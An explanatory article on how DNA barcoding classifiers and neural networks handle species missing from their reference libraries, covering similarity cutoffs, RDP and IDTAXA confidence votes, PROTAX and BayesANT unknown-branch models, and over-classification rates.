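# Detecting what a classifier was never taught to recognise: DNA libraries, neural networks and AI safety monitors

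## What does a classifier do with something that is not on its list?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and those labels determine the possible answers. A classifier that can answer only with categories from its training data is called a closed-set classifier. If an item belongs to none of those categories, the classifier still gives it one of their labels, an error called misfiling.

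Biologists who identify species from fragments of DNA constantly deal with misclassification, because most species are missing from the collections of labelled DNA they search. They have developed methods that let a program return "not in the library", and some have measured how often these methods fail. Designers of neural networks study the same problem as open-set recognition (classifying items from known categories and rejecting the rest) and out-of-distribution detection (flagging items unlike the training data). The problem also affects guard models, classifiers that label an AI system's conversations or actions safe or unsafe, because they can label a new kind of harm as safe.

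### Why the answer is always a known label

The simplest DNA classifier takes a short string of the letters A, C, G and T from an unidentified organism, compares it with every sequence in a reference library (the set of labelled sequences) and returns the name attached to the most similar one. Edgar (2018), in *Accuracy of taxonomy prediction for 16S rRNA and fungal ITS sequences*, calls this a top-hit classifier and notes that a species missing from the library always gets another species' name if the search finds any hit. Suppose a beetle's nearest match is only 91% identical to it. The program calculates that figure but returns the name exactly as it would for a 100% match.

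A neural network reaches the same result by another route. Fujisawa and Imai (2026), in *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding*, trained networks to tell apart the species within each of twenty insect genera. Each network turns every DNA letter into a row of four numbers (A becomes 1, 0, 0, 0), runs the resulting table through layers that pick out local patterns, and condenses it to 128 numbers. The last layers convert those into one score $z_i$ for each known species $i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

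$p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$

The sum in softmax includes only the species on the list, so their probabilities add up to one and leave nothing for "some other species". If three species have scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives the top species a probability of about 94%. Lowering every score by three, to 1, −2 and −3, gives the same result because only the differences between scores matter. The 94% compares the listed species only with one another, so it does not measure whether the insect belongs to any of them.

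More training data of the same kind doesn't change this. SpeciesNet, which identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, was trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) still counts it among the systems that cannot identify a species from outside their training data. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, describes the closed-set assumption as the norm among image models for biodiversity. Users also can't rely on low confidence as a warning. According to *CUBE* (2026), which proposes a method for recognising unknown insects in images, the hardest unknowns closely resemble just a few known species and can be "confidently absorbed" by one of them.

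### Identifying many species from one sample

In 2003 Paul Hebert and colleagues proposed that a 648-letter fragment of one mitochondrial gene, COI, could distinguish all animal species. They called the idea DNA barcoding, as *Assessment of BOLD and GenBank* recounts. Biologists use different markers for other groups, including 16S, a ribosomal RNA gene, for bacteria and the internal transcribed spacer (ITS) for fungi. A good marker differs between species and varies little within one.

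Metabarcoding applies the same idea to a mixture, such as the contents of an insect trap, a scoop of soil or a bottle of seawater. *Prospects and challenges of implementing DNA metabarcoding for high-throughput insect surveillance* (Piper, Batovska and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual workflow. A laboratory extracts DNA from the whole sample, makes many copies of the marker, and sequences the copies in bulk. Many sequencing machines cannot read the full barcode at once, so researchers often use a shorter stretch of it, which carries less information.

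The individual sequences, called reads, contain copying and sequencing errors, so software first groups them. One common method puts reads that are at least 97% similar into an operational taxonomic unit (OTU), which stands in for a species. The 97% cutoff is a compromise. Piper and colleagues point out that genetic distances between species vary a lot across groups, so one cutoff can split a single species into several units or lump several species into one. Newer methods use statistical models to separate errors from real variation, and keep each distinct sequence as an amplicon sequence variant (ASV), even if it differs from another by a single letter. Either way, the result is a list of sequences to look up in the library. Piper and colleagues found in 2019 that taking the nearest match was still the most widely used way to look them up.

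### How much the library lacks

According to figures that Fujisawa and Imai cite, fewer than 20% of described invertebrate species have sequence records in public repositories, and taxonomists have described only about 20% of land arthropod species (insects, spiders and their relatives). If the first figure also held for land arthropods, a land arthropod species picked at random would have less than a 4% chance of being in a library under its own name. This estimate is crude, and surveys catch common species more often than a random draw would, but it gives the order of magnitude.

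The 20% may be too high. It comes from Nigel Stork's *How Many Species of Insects and Other Terrestrial Arthropods Are There*, which estimated that there are about 5.5 million insect species, of which 1 million are named. In July 2026 Colwell, Guzman and colleagues raised the total to between 14 and 20 million in *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*. They started with 1.6 million barcoded insects trapped in one Costa Rican reserve, corrected for species the traps had missed, and scaled up to the whole Earth using ratios from better-known groups such as trees. The result depends heavily on that scaling, but Stork told Scientific American that the new calculations were "a game changer". Counts of described insect species range from 1.2 million, in UConn Today's *There May Be Three Times as Many Insect Species as Previously Thought*, to the 1.5 million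 that Guzman gave Scientific American, so between 6% and 11% of insect species have names if the new estimate is right.

Libraries also hold many sequences without a species name. The Barcode of Life Data System (BOLD), which with GenBank is one of the two main public libraries for animals, sorts its animal barcodes into clusters that usually correspond to species. In 2026 BOLD counted 1,422,394 such clusters and 287,358 formally described animal species, roughly five clusters for each name. A biologist whose sequence matches an unnamed cluster learns that somebody has collected this animal before, but not what it is.

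Coverage can be just as thin for a single region. Teixeira, Aylagas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps and Data Ambiguities in DNA Reference Libraries*, checked two lists of annelids (segmented worms) recorded around the Arabian Peninsula. Only 24% of the 498 species on one list and 23% of the 892 on the other had barcodes. The same team sequenced the organisms that had settled on 135 artificial structures left on coral reefs, mostly in the Red Sea, and grouped the annelid sequences into 1,350 species-like units. Between 0 and 14 of those units received a species name, depending on the classification method and database.

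### A harmless insect reported as a pest

Biosecurity agencies trap insects to catch invasive species before they spread, and metabarcoding would let them check everything in a trap at once. Piper and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. If a trap catches a probably harmless insect that nobody has ever sequenced, and its closest relative in the library is a known pest, the nearest-match program reports that the trap contains the pest.

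The content of the libraries may make false reports of pests more likely. Piper and colleagues note that concerted sequencing efforts have given the main databases broad coverage of insects of biosecurity concern. If a pest has a record and its harmless relatives have none, a classifier will tend to match the relatives' sequences to the pest. Exporting countries have to demonstrate that an area is free of particular pests, and *Developing a non-destructive metabarcoding protocol for detection of pest insects* warns that erroneous detections can have severe environmental and economic consequences.

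Real surveys do sometimes report pests that aren't there. *Comparison of traditional and DNA metabarcoding samples for monitoring tropical soil arthropods* describes two metabarcoding records from Barro Colorado Island in Panama that were most likely errors. Both were of *Tetramorium* ants that are invasive urban pests from Asia. Nobody established the cause, and contamination or a sequencing error could have produced the same records, so the case is only weak evidence of misfiling.

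The opposite error is also possible. If a newly arrived pest is missing from the library and its nearest match is a harmless native species, the program reports the native species, so nobody has a reason to look at the specimen again.

### Three kinds of error

Any name a classifier gives to something not on its list is wrong, but its error rate for things on the list can be much lower. In simulations with insect barcodes, *Comparative performances of DNA barcoding across insect orders* found that nearest-match identification was wrong at most 5.2% of the time when the library contained the right species.

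Edgar therefore counts errors separately. In a test set of sequences whose true names the tester knows, K is the number of sequences whose name is in the library and L is the number whose name is not.

- Over-classification (OC) means giving a name to a sequence whose true name is absent. Its rate is OC/L.
- Misclassification (MC) means giving the wrong name when the right one was available. Its rate is MC/K.
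- Under-classification (UC) means withholding a name when the right one was available. Its rate is UC/K.

Each rate divides the errors by the number of chances to make them. Over-classification is the DNA term for misfiling.

In an example with invented counts, a program receives 100 sequences, 60 from genera in the library and 40 from genera that are missing.

| | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
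| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genus in the library (K = 60) | 45 | 6 | 9 |
| Genus missing (L = 40) | – | 10 | 30 |

The misclassification rate is 6/60, or 10%, the under-classification rate is 9/60, or 15%, and the over-classification rate is 10/40, or 25%. Edgar also defines an overall accuracy, the number of correct names divided by K + OC, which is 45/70 here, or 64%. This measure does not count the 30 missing genera that the program correctly left unnamed.

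Given the same 100 sequences, a nearest-match program, which never withholds a name, might get 51 of the 60 from known genera right and 9 wrong. It would also name all 40 from missing genera, so its over-classification rate would be 100% and its accuracy 51%. But if the tester had left out those 40, the nearest-match program would have scored higher than the more cautious one, 85% against 75%. Edgar criticises several earlier benchmarks because most of their test sequences came from taxa already in the library, while in practice many sequences belong to no named genus.

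### Thresholds

A program needs a score and a cutoff to withhold a name. It gives a name only when the score meets the cutoff. The score may be the similarity to the nearest match or a measure of confidence, which DNA classifiers compute in several ways.

Lowering the confidence cutoff leaves fewer known genera unnamed but produces more false names. Edgar tested the RDP classifier, a standard program for bacterial sequences that attaches a confidence score to each name, on a short region of the 16S gene. At the 80% cutoff its developers recommend, the program correctly named 51.3% of the genera on its list, left 43.5% unnamed and misnamed 5.2%. It also gave a false name to 14.8% of the genera missing from the list. At a 50% cutoff, it correctly named 65.6% of the listed genera, left 18.0% unnamed and misnamed 16.4%, while the share of missing genera given a false name rose to 43.0%.

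Every cutoff involves this trade-off because the scores of known and missing groups overlap a lot. Edgar found that when two sequences from that region are 95% identical, the lowest rank they share is about equally likely to be genus, family, order or class. A cutoff near that point will accept many organisms from missing genera and reject others whose genus is in the library.

Two further measures describe how well a program flags unknowns. Recall is the share of the items that should be flagged which are flagged. The false positive rate is the share of the items that should *not* be flagged which are flagged. If an unnamed sequence in the invented example counts as flagged, recall is 30/40, or 75%, and the false positive rate is 9/60, or 15%. (Edgar cautions against reading every blank as "not in the library", since a program may also leave a name out because two known species share the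 same sequence.)

Whether an error counts as a false positive or a miss depends on what the flag stands for. If a program reports a harmless insect that isn't on its list as a pest, a quarantine officer would call that a false positive. Someone testing whether the program notices unknown species would call it a miss, because the program should have flagged the insect as unknown.

Fujisawa and Imai set the cutoff for each species so that about 95% of its known samples pass, which fixes the false positive rate at roughly 5%. They then measure how many unknowns also pass. Whether a 5% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how common unknowns are. Suppose the detector flags 80% of unknowns. Among 1,000 sequences of which 20 are unknown, it flags 16 unknowns and 49 sequences from known species, so about three in four flags are false. If 600 of the 1,000 are unknown, it flags 480 unknowns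 and only 20 sequences from known species.

### New species and new conditions

An item can look unfamiliar even though its category is on the list. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a model trained on daylight photographs that then receives infrared images taken at night. The images look very different from the training data, but the animals are known species, so the model should still name them.

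Machine-learning researchers call an item in-distribution if it comes from the same categories and conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The infrared picture of a known animal is OOD because of its conditions, and a daylight picture of an unlisted animal is OOD because of its category. An OOD detector scores how much an item differs from the training data and flags it if the score is above a threshold, so it may flag both pictures. In open-set recognition, flagging the known animal is a mistake. Fujisawa and Imai use "out-of-distribution" only for species absent from the library.

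Sequencing errors are the DNA equivalent of the infrared camera because they can make a known species look new. Fujisawa and Imai randomly replaced 2% of the letters in their test sequences, or 13 letters in a barcode of 650, and left the training sequences clean, as they would be in a real library. A specimen that differs from its nearest library record by 1.5% passes a 97% similarity threshold. With another 2% of its letters wrong, its similarity drops to about 96.5%, and the program classifies it as new. In their tests, naming known species remained highly accurate even with short, noisy fragments. Noise had a greater effect on the detection of unknown species, which got much worse once the fragments were shorter than 300 letters.

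## How do DNA classifiers decide that a sequence is not in the library?

Every sequence has a nearest match in the library, even when its species is missing, so a program needs another measurement to decide when not to assign a name. Some programs measure how similar the match is. Others measure how consistently one known group matches better than the rest. PROTAX and BayesANT, two programs based on probability models, treat "unknown" as a possible answer and weigh it against the known names. The choice of method matters because a group can match a sequence better than every other group in the library and still match it poorly.

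### Similarity cutoffs

The simplest method finds the nearest match in the library and accepts it only if it meets a minimum similarity. *IDTAXA* (Murali, Bhargava and Wright, 2018) describes a common version for bacteria. A sequence that differs by more than about 5% from everything in the library gets no genus name, though it may get the name of a broader group such as a family.

A similarity cutoff tests absolute fit, meaning how close the best match is, regardless of the other matches. The cutoff is hard to choose. Edgar traces the popular 97% to work on bacteria by Stackebrandt and Goebel in 1994, when few 16S sequences were available. They found that 97% similarity in the 16S gene corresponded roughly to a score of 70% in an older laboratory test of how readily two strains' DNA pairs up, which microbiologists already used as a working definition of a species. Edgar's *Updating the 97%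 identity threshold for 16S ribosomal RNA OTUs* (2018) repeated the exercise with a large set of high-quality sequences. According to the summary on drive5, Edgar's website, two 16S sequences that are 97% identical almost never come from the same species. The best cutoff was 99% for the full gene and 100% for V4, a short region that many surveys sequence, so a single misread letter in V4 is enough to rule out a match.

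Animal species can be easier to tell apart. In butterflies and moths, the COI barcode differs by 6.8% on average between species in the same genus, but by only 0.25% between individuals of one species, according to figures cited in *PROTAX-GPU* (Li, Ratnasingham and colleagues, 2024). A 97% similarity cutoff, which allows a 3% difference, falls between those averages.

Cutoffs are harder to set for yeasts. *Convolutional neural networks improve fungal classification* found that the cutoffs that best reproduced the existing classification of yeast barcodes were about 99.4% for species, 93% for genera and 59.4% for classes. For families and orders there were two best values, around 60% and 85%, so no single cutoff worked well. The right cutoff also varies within a rank. *The evolving species concepts used for yeasts* notes that species of *Debaryomyces* have very similar barcodes while *Metschnikowia*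 is highly variable, so one cutoff can't suit both.

One remedy is to give each group its own cutoff. The program dnabarcoder does this by trying different values on labelled sequences and keeping the one that best recovers the known groups. It also corrects for short overlaps between sequences, which can give misleadingly high similarity scores. According to *Advancing Yeast Identification Using High‐Throughput DNA Barcode Data*, if the overlap's length $l$ is below a required minimum $m$, the program multiplies the similarity score by $l/m$. With a minimum of 400 letters, a 98% match over 200 letters therefore counts as 49%.

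Group-specific cutoffs need data, though. *A curated soil fungal dataset to advance fungal ecology and conservation research* set a local cutoff only where a group had at least ten subgroups and 30 sequences, and no subgroup supplied half or more of the sequences. Other groups got a cutoff estimated from a much wider set of fungi. The least-studied groups, which are the most likely to have species missing from the library, therefore get these broader estimates.

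No cutoff can separate species whose barcodes are almost the same. Zito, Rigon and Dunson (2022), in *Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding allowing discovery of new taxa*, examined the cases in which their classifier wrongly chose a taxon from the library. On average, the sequence was 98.3% similar to the taxon it was mistaken for, so a 97% cutoff would have accepted the typical case.

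### The RDP classifier and its votes

The RDP classifier does not require choosing a distance. Wang, Garrity and colleagues designed it for bacterial 16S genes and described it in *Naïve Bayesian Classifier for Rapid Assignment of rRNA Sequences* (2007). It cuts each sequence into overlapping eight-letter "words", or k-mers with k = 8, so a sequence of 400 letters has 393 of them. The program records only which words are present, not where they occur.

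For each genus $G$ with $M$ library sequences, of which $m(w)$ contain the word $w$, the program estimates the chance that a member of the genus contains the word:

$P(w \mid G) = \dfrac{m(w) + P_w}{M + 1}$

Here $P_w$ is roughly the share of all library sequences that contain the word. It keeps the estimate above zero when no sequence in the genus contains the word. For a genus with one library sequence and a word found in 10% of the library, the estimate is 1.1/2, or 0.55, if that sequence contains the word, and 0.1/2, or 0.05, if it doesn't. The program multiplies these estimates over all the words in the unidentified sequence and picks the genus with the largest product. The method is called "naive" because multiplying treats the words as independent, even though overlapping words aren't.

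The product is tiny, and Wang and colleagues write that "we ignore the actual numerical probability estimate". They measure confidence by resampling. The program draws one-eighth of the sequence's words at random (a word can be drawn more than once), picks the best genus from those words, and repeats this 100 times. If it picks *Escherichia* in 85 of the 100 rounds, the confidence for that genus is 85%. The confidence for a family is the sum of the confidences for all its genera.

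These votes measure relative fit, or how reliably one genus beats the others. Suppose an unidentified 400-letter sequence belongs to a genus missing from the library. Its closest relative in the library is 90% identical to it, and the next closest is 80% identical. If the differences are scattered at random, the sequence shares about 43% of its words with the closer relative ($0.9^8$) and about 17% with the other ($0.8^8$). Each round draws about 49 words, of which roughly 21 match the closer relative and 8 match the other. The closer relative wins nearly every round and gets a confidence near 100%, even though it lacks more than half of the sequence's words. The softmax probabilities of a neural network have the same flaw.

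Murali and colleagues tested several programs on sequences that came from no organism. The RDP classifier often assigned simple repeats, such as ACACAC, to a genus with 80–100% confidence. A repeat contains only a handful of different words, so if a single library genus contains one of them, the classifier picks that genus in almost every round. Random strings of letters were often classified as Bacteria or Archaea with high confidence.

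A low vote share is some evidence that a sequence is not in the library, and in *Using the RDP Classifier to Predict Taxonomic Novelty*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2012) tried to use it to detect new organisms. They scored fragments from known and missing genera and chose the cutoff that best separated the two. Four-fifths of the fragments used to set the cutoff came from missing genera, because they reasoned that about 95% of organisms in soil may be new. The signal is weak because votes depend on what else is in the library. A sequence from a missing genus looks new if two equally distant relatives in the library split its votes. If only one of those relatives were in the library, it would collect all the votes and the same sequence would look known. A sequence from a listed genus can also split the vote if another listed genus has nearly the same barcode.

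A given vote share does not mean the same thing in every library. Porter, Gibson and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and accurate taxonomic classification of insect (class Insecta) cytochrome c oxidase*, trained the RDP classifier on three sets of insect barcodes. To assign insects from a Costa Rican trap to orders, they required 20% of the votes with one training set, 60% with another, and no minimum with the third.

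### IDTAXA weights the votes

Murali and colleagues built IDTAXA, which keeps the resampling but gives poor matches less weight. It first narrows the search by moving down the taxonomy from the root. At each step it resamples the k-mers that best distinguish the available branches, and it continues only if one branch wins at least 98 of 100 rounds. When it stops, every group below that point remains a candidate. IDTAXA then represents each candidate by a single sequence, so a genus with hundreds of library sequences has no advantage over a genus with one.

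It also gives each k-mer a weight, $\log(n/(1+f))$, where $n$ is the number of groups in the library and $f$ is the sum of the k-mer's frequencies across those groups. A k-mer that almost every group contains gets a weight near zero, because it is little help in working out where a sequence belongs. With natural logarithms and a library of 2,472 genera, a k-mer that is almost unique gets a weight near 7.8.

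In each of 100 rounds IDTAXA samples some of the sequence's k-mers, adds up the weights of those found in each candidate, and names the candidate with the highest total as the winner. The confidence for group $j$ is then

$\text{confidence}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \dfrac{h_{ij}}{d_{\text{avg}}}$

where $h_{ij}$ is the weight that group $j$ matched in round $i$ if it won that round, and zero if it lost. The denominator $d_{\text{avg}}$ is the average weight that a perfect match would have collected. A group that wins every round with a perfect match scores 100. A group that wins every round but matches only 43% of the available weight scores 43, where the RDP classifier would report 100. The default cutoff is 60, so IDTAXA would withhold the name. In practice the distant relative from the earlier example would probably score below 43, because the words it shares with the sequence are likely to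 be common ones with low weights.

The sampling rule excludes the artificial repeats. IDTAXA draws about $l^{0.47}$ k-mers from a sequence of length $l$, or about 17 from 400 letters. If the whole sequence has no more distinct k-mers than that, IDTAXA assigns it zero confidence.

Like the RDP classifier, IDTAXA adds the scores of all groups below a given rank to get the confidence at that rank. Murali and colleagues give this example of a result:

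| Rank | Name | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Root | 99% |
| Domain | Bacteria | 98% |
| Phylum | Proteobacteria | 93% |
| Class | Gammaproteobacteria | 89% |
| Order | Enterobacteriales | 82% |
| Family | Enterobacteriaceae | 80% |
| Genus | *Escherichia* | 32% |

The genus falls below 60%, so the program reports "unclassified Enterobacteriaceae". Of the family's 80 points, 32 come from *Escherichia* and 48 from other genera, and the 99% at the root means that the winners together matched almost all of the available weight. So the sequence fits the library well, but different genera keep winning. That could happen with a new genus or with a known one whose 16S gene resembles its neighbours'. Murali and colleagues conclude only that the genus is undetermined. Lan and colleagues, using RDP votes, take a very similar pattern (high confidence in Enterobacteriales, low confidence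 in *Escherichia*) as evidence of a new genus.

IDTAXA scores a sequence differently when it is far from everything in the library. If one distant relative wins every round with a score of 43, the family, the order and the root also score 43, and the program reports no group. Murali and colleagues saw this when they ran IDTAXA and the RDP classifier on bacteria from a human gut and from sediment. IDTAXA tended to leave sequences unclassified at the root where the RDP classifier called them Bacteria or Archaea. This is cautious, but it can lose a correct family name along with a doubtful genus.

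### Retreating to a broader group

A missing species often has relatives in the library, so a program can still assign it to a broader group. For example, a beetle whose species and genus are both missing may belong to a well-known family. IDTAXA finds the right level by adding up confidence. Another common rule uses the lowest common ancestor, the smallest group that contains all the good matches. If a sequence matches three species above the cutoff and they belong to two genera of one family, the program returns the family. According to *Ribosomal Database Project* (Cole, Wang and colleagues, 2013), the RDP's SeqMatch tool applies this rule to a fixed number of top matches.

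The rule returns a broader group only when the matches come from different species. If the library contains just one species close enough to pass the cutoff, the smallest group containing all the matches is that species, and the program returns its name. Sparse coverage therefore makes the answer more specific, when it should make it less specific.

Phylogenetic placement uses an evolutionary tree to avoid this. The tips of the tree are library sequences, and the branches are ancestral lineages. A placement program tries attaching the unidentified sequence at different points and calculates how probable its letters would be at each. A sequence from a listed species should attach close to that species' tip. A sequence from a missing species may attach to an internal branch, such as the one leading to all five listed species of a genus. That would mean its lineage split off before those five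 separated, so naming any one of them would be wrong.

A new lineage's position in the tree doesn't determine how to classify it. A lineage that joins just below a genus could be an unusual member of that genus or the first known member of a neighbouring one, because taxonomists decide where a genus begins. Murali and colleagues criticise both distance cutoffs and tree methods on these grounds, saying it is often unclear whether a new tip represents a new group or extends an old one.

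Placement is also slow. *A rapid phylogeny-based method for accurate community profiling of large-scale metabarcoding datasets* (Pipes and Nielsen, 2024) reports that pplacer, the most cited placement program, took more than seven minutes and over 10 gigabytes of memory to place one sequence on a tree of 1,600. Time and memory both grow in proportion to the size of the library, and COI libraries have at least 1.5 million sequences.

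The program Tronko saves time by letting a sequence attach only at the existing tips and forks of the evolutionary tree. For each of these points, it stores the probability of every DNA letter at every position. If an ancestor had an A at some position with probability 0.9, a sequence with an A there adds 0.1 to the expected number of mismatches, and a sequence with a different letter adds nearly 1. Tronko scores the tips and forks this way and returns the lowest common ancestor of the best-scoring points. A sequence that resembles a reconstructed ancestor more than it resembles any living species therefore gets the name of the ancestor's group. Users can widen the range of scores that count as "best", which makes the program name a broader group.

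Newer neural networks for barcodes have been tested less on falling back to a broader rank when a sequence's genus is missing from the library. *Enhancing DNA Foundation Models to Address Masking Inefficiencies* (2025) introduced BarcodeMAE, which uses a dataset where the test species are missing from the labelled training data but their genera are always present. Its successor, *BarcodeMAE+* (2026), matches sequences from unseen species to their nearest neighbours in a reference set. On a dataset built this way, a nearest-neighbour search can do well by finding the right genus, and it never has to recognise that a genus is missing.

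### PROTAX adds an unknown branch

PROTAX includes "unknown" as a possible answer at every taxonomic level. In *Unbiased probabilistic taxonomic classification for DNA barcoding*, Somervuo, Koskela and colleagues (2015) start from a full list of named species, including those with no library sequence, and add a branch to each group for anything taxonomists have not discovered. This lets the program distinguish a named species that is missing from the library from one that has not been named.

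The calculation runs from the top of the tree to the bottom. *High resolution DNA barcode library for European butterflies* describes a typical case: a sequence starts with a probability of 1 of being a butterfly or moth, and the program divides that among the families, then each family's share among its subfamilies, then genera, then species. At each division, branch $i$ gets

$P(i) = \dfrac{w_i \, e^{x_i \cdot \beta}}{\sum_k w_k \, e^{x_k \cdot \beta}}$

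This is softmax with one more term in the sum. The numbers in $x_i$ describe the branch, mainly how similar its library sequences are to the unidentified one, and $\beta$ holds coefficients learned from training data. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for every known branch. For the unknown branch, it is the number of missing branches the user expects, which defaults to 1.

Somervuo and colleagues illustrate this with a genus of three known species, of which A and B have library sequences and C has none. With their example coefficients, the unknown branch always scores $e^0 = 1$, C always scores $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$, and a species with similarity $s$ scores $e^{-2+8s}$. The similarities for A and B below are invented, and the second row lowers both by the same amount.

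| Similarity to A | Similarity to B | A | B | C or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 35% | 16% | 49% |

A is about 2.2 times as probable as B in both rows because the gap between their scores hasn't changed. An ordinary softmax over A and B would therefore give A 69% in both rows. Here C and the unknown branch keep fixed scores while the scores of A and B fall, so the combined share of C and the unknown branch rises from 1% to 49%. Adding an option whose score doesn't depend on similarity makes the result depend on how high the scores of A and B are, as well as on the gap between them.

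The coefficients determine how quickly that happens, and PROTAX has to learn them without any sequences from undiscovered species, so its training procedure simulates missing groups using the library. To imitate an unknown genus, it picks a sequence and removes the rest of that genus from the library. To imitate a named species with no library record, it picks a sequence and removes all others from the same species. Repeating this many times trains the model on the similarities that occur when the right answer is absent. The model also estimates what fraction of library labels are wrong, which keeps it from treating a perfect match as certain. Somervuo and colleagues note that this fraction may exceed 10% in fungi.

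The user can choose how often the procedure imitates each situation. By default it treats every branch as equally likely, so in a family with two known genera, each known genus and an unknown genus get a probability of one-third. A specialist who knows that a group is badly studied can raise the weight on its unknown branch. If ten missing species were expected instead of one, and nothing else changed, the probability of "C or unknown" in the second row of the table would be 84%.

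*An efficient and robust laboratory workflow and tetrapod database*, a study of vertebrate DNA from the environment, used PROTAX because the library for the study area was known to be incomplete and PROTAX can estimate the probability that a sequence belongs to a group missing from it.

### BayesANT estimates the chance of something new

PROTAX starts from an assumption about how many branches are missing. BayesANT, the classifier of Zito and colleagues, estimates the chance of something new from the library itself. It uses a rule called the Pitman–Yor process. Suppose the library has $n$ sequences from $k$ taxa, and taxon $j$ has $n_j$ of them. Before the program reads the next sequence's DNA, the probabilities are

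$P(\text{taxon } j) = \dfrac{n_j - \sigma}{\alpha + n}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \dfrac{\alpha + \sigma k}{\alpha + n}$

In Zito and colleagues' worked example, the library has 19 sequences from 4 taxa, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. A taxon with 10 sequences gets a probability of (10 − 0.25)/20, or 0.4875. A new taxon gets (1 + 4 × 0.25)/20, or 0.10, and the other three known taxa share the remaining 0.4125. In effect, the formula moves a quarter of a sequence from each known taxon to the "new" category, so the probability of a new taxon rises with the number of taxa already in the library. If the same 19 sequences had come from 12 taxa, that probability would be 0.20.

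BayesANT estimates $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ separately for each rank, using the values that best explain the pattern of common and rare taxa in the library. It applies the rule at every level of the tree and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A sequence from a new genus must also be from a new species, so everything below a new branch is new with probability 1.

BayesANT then uses Bayes' rule to take the DNA sequence into account. It multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of observing the sequence if it came from that taxon, and rescales the results to add up to one. For a known taxon, it calculates the likelihood by counting the letters at each position in the taxon's library sequences. A new taxon has no library sequences, so BayesANT uses the letters typical of the group around it. For a new species in a known genus, these are the letters typical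 of the genus as a whole rather than those of any particular species.

For example, at one position A might have a probability of 0.7 across the genus and each other letter 0.1, while all ten sequences of the known taxon have an A. If BayesANT gives the genus-wide pattern as much weight as one extra sequence, the probability of an A in the known taxon is 10.7/11, or 0.97, and the probability of a G is 0.1/11, or 0.009. For a new taxon, the probabilities remain 0.7 and 0.1. An A in the unidentified sequence therefore favours the known taxon by a factor of 1.4, and a G favours the new taxon by a factor of 11.

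The known taxon starts ahead by 0.4875 to 0.10, or about 4.9 to 1. If the sequence matches it at 20 such positions and differs at two, the known taxon leads by about 29 to 1. If it differs at five, the new taxon leads by about 46 to 1. The sequence counts as new when a generic member of the genus explains it better than the known taxon does, after allowing for the starting probabilities. The calculation uses no similarity cutoff.

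This only works if the description of a new taxon is realistic. If BayesANT gave all four letters equal probability at every position in a new taxon's barcode, the new taxon would fit any real insect barcode badly, and BayesANT would choose known taxa too often. Zito and colleagues warn that such uniform probabilities lead the model to underestimate how much is new.

The calculation also treats positions as independent, which can make the result far too certain over a 658-letter barcode. BayesANT corrects for this by raising every final probability to a power, about 0.1 in its tests, and rescaling. At a power of 0.1, odds of $10^{20}$ to 1 become 100 to 1, and the ranking of the candidate species does not change.

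### When the library is a skewed sample

The Pitman–Yor rule treats the next sequence as another draw from the process that filled the library, but reference libraries rarely grow that way. In the largest genus-level training set that Porter and colleagues built, half of the sequences came from butterflies and moths and 11% from flies. In a release of barcodes from the International Barcode of Life project, 10% came from butterflies and moths and 54% from flies.

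The rule adjusts for uneven sampling effort, so unevenness isn't always harmful. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a fly genus with three sequences from three species gets a 44% chance that the next species is new, while a moth genus with 100 sequences from five species gets 2%. The moth estimate is sensible if the sequences came from the places where the program will be used, but it may be much too low if they all came from one well-studied country and the next trap is in a rainforest. Curation can cause the opposite error. If a library keeps only one sequence per species, the rule predicts new species almost everywhere, because no species appears in the data more than once.

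PROTAX has a similar weakness. Zito and colleagues point out that it can find too many or too few new species if its training data are unrepresentative. Laji.fi's public *Protax* identification service uses a model trained for Finnish insects, and about 150 taxonomists helped to assemble its library. According to Li and colleagues, about 75% of ant species in Madagascar are undocumented. A model tuned to Finland would probably give too little weight to unknown branches there.

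The harm from a wrong starting probability depends on the DNA. Suppose BayesANT gives "new" a 10% chance in a place where the true figure is 60%. It then understates the odds of "new" by a factor of 13.5. In the example above, a single mismatching letter shifts those odds by a factor of 11, so many mismatches will easily outweigh the error. A new species with a close relative in the library may have too few mismatches to do so, and such a species is also the most likely to pass a similarity cutoff.

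## How often do DNA classifiers still name a species that is not there?

Nobody can measure the over-classification rate on an ordinary field sample, because nobody knows which of its species are missing from the library. In *Most soil and litter arthropods are unidentifiable based on current DNA barcode reference libraries*, most trials placed one pseudoscorpion in the correct genus, but its species name came from a record only 94.54% identical to its sequence. That name may be a false positive, though the survey could not confirm this.

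Researchers therefore use a held-out category test, in which they take sequences whose names they know, remove some of the species or genera from the library, and check whether the program still names those sequences. The rate of false names ranges from almost zero to 100%, depending on the program, what the researchers removed, and how often the program may decline to answer.

### Ways of removing species from the library

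In leave-one-out testing, a researcher removes one sequence from the library, retrains the program on the rest, classifies the removed sequence, and repeats this for every sequence. If the sequence was the only one from its genus, the library no longer contains that genus, so any genus name the program gives is an over-classification. In the bacterial library that Murali and colleagues used to test IDTAXA, 1,119 of the 2,472 genera have one sequence, while *Streptomyces*, at the other extreme, has 594.

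Leave-clade-out testing removes whole groups from the library. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Taxonomic Classifiers in Marine Vertebrate eDNA Studies*, Bayer, Bennett and colleagues (2025) deleted a random 30%, 50% or 70% of the families in their libraries, ten times each. Kraken2, which matches k-mers, produced more false positives at its default settings than BLAST and MMSeqs2, which search for similar sequences. Edgar objects that this design fixes in advance which rank is new. A biologist with a sequence from soil doesn't know whether its species, genus or whole family is missing from the library.

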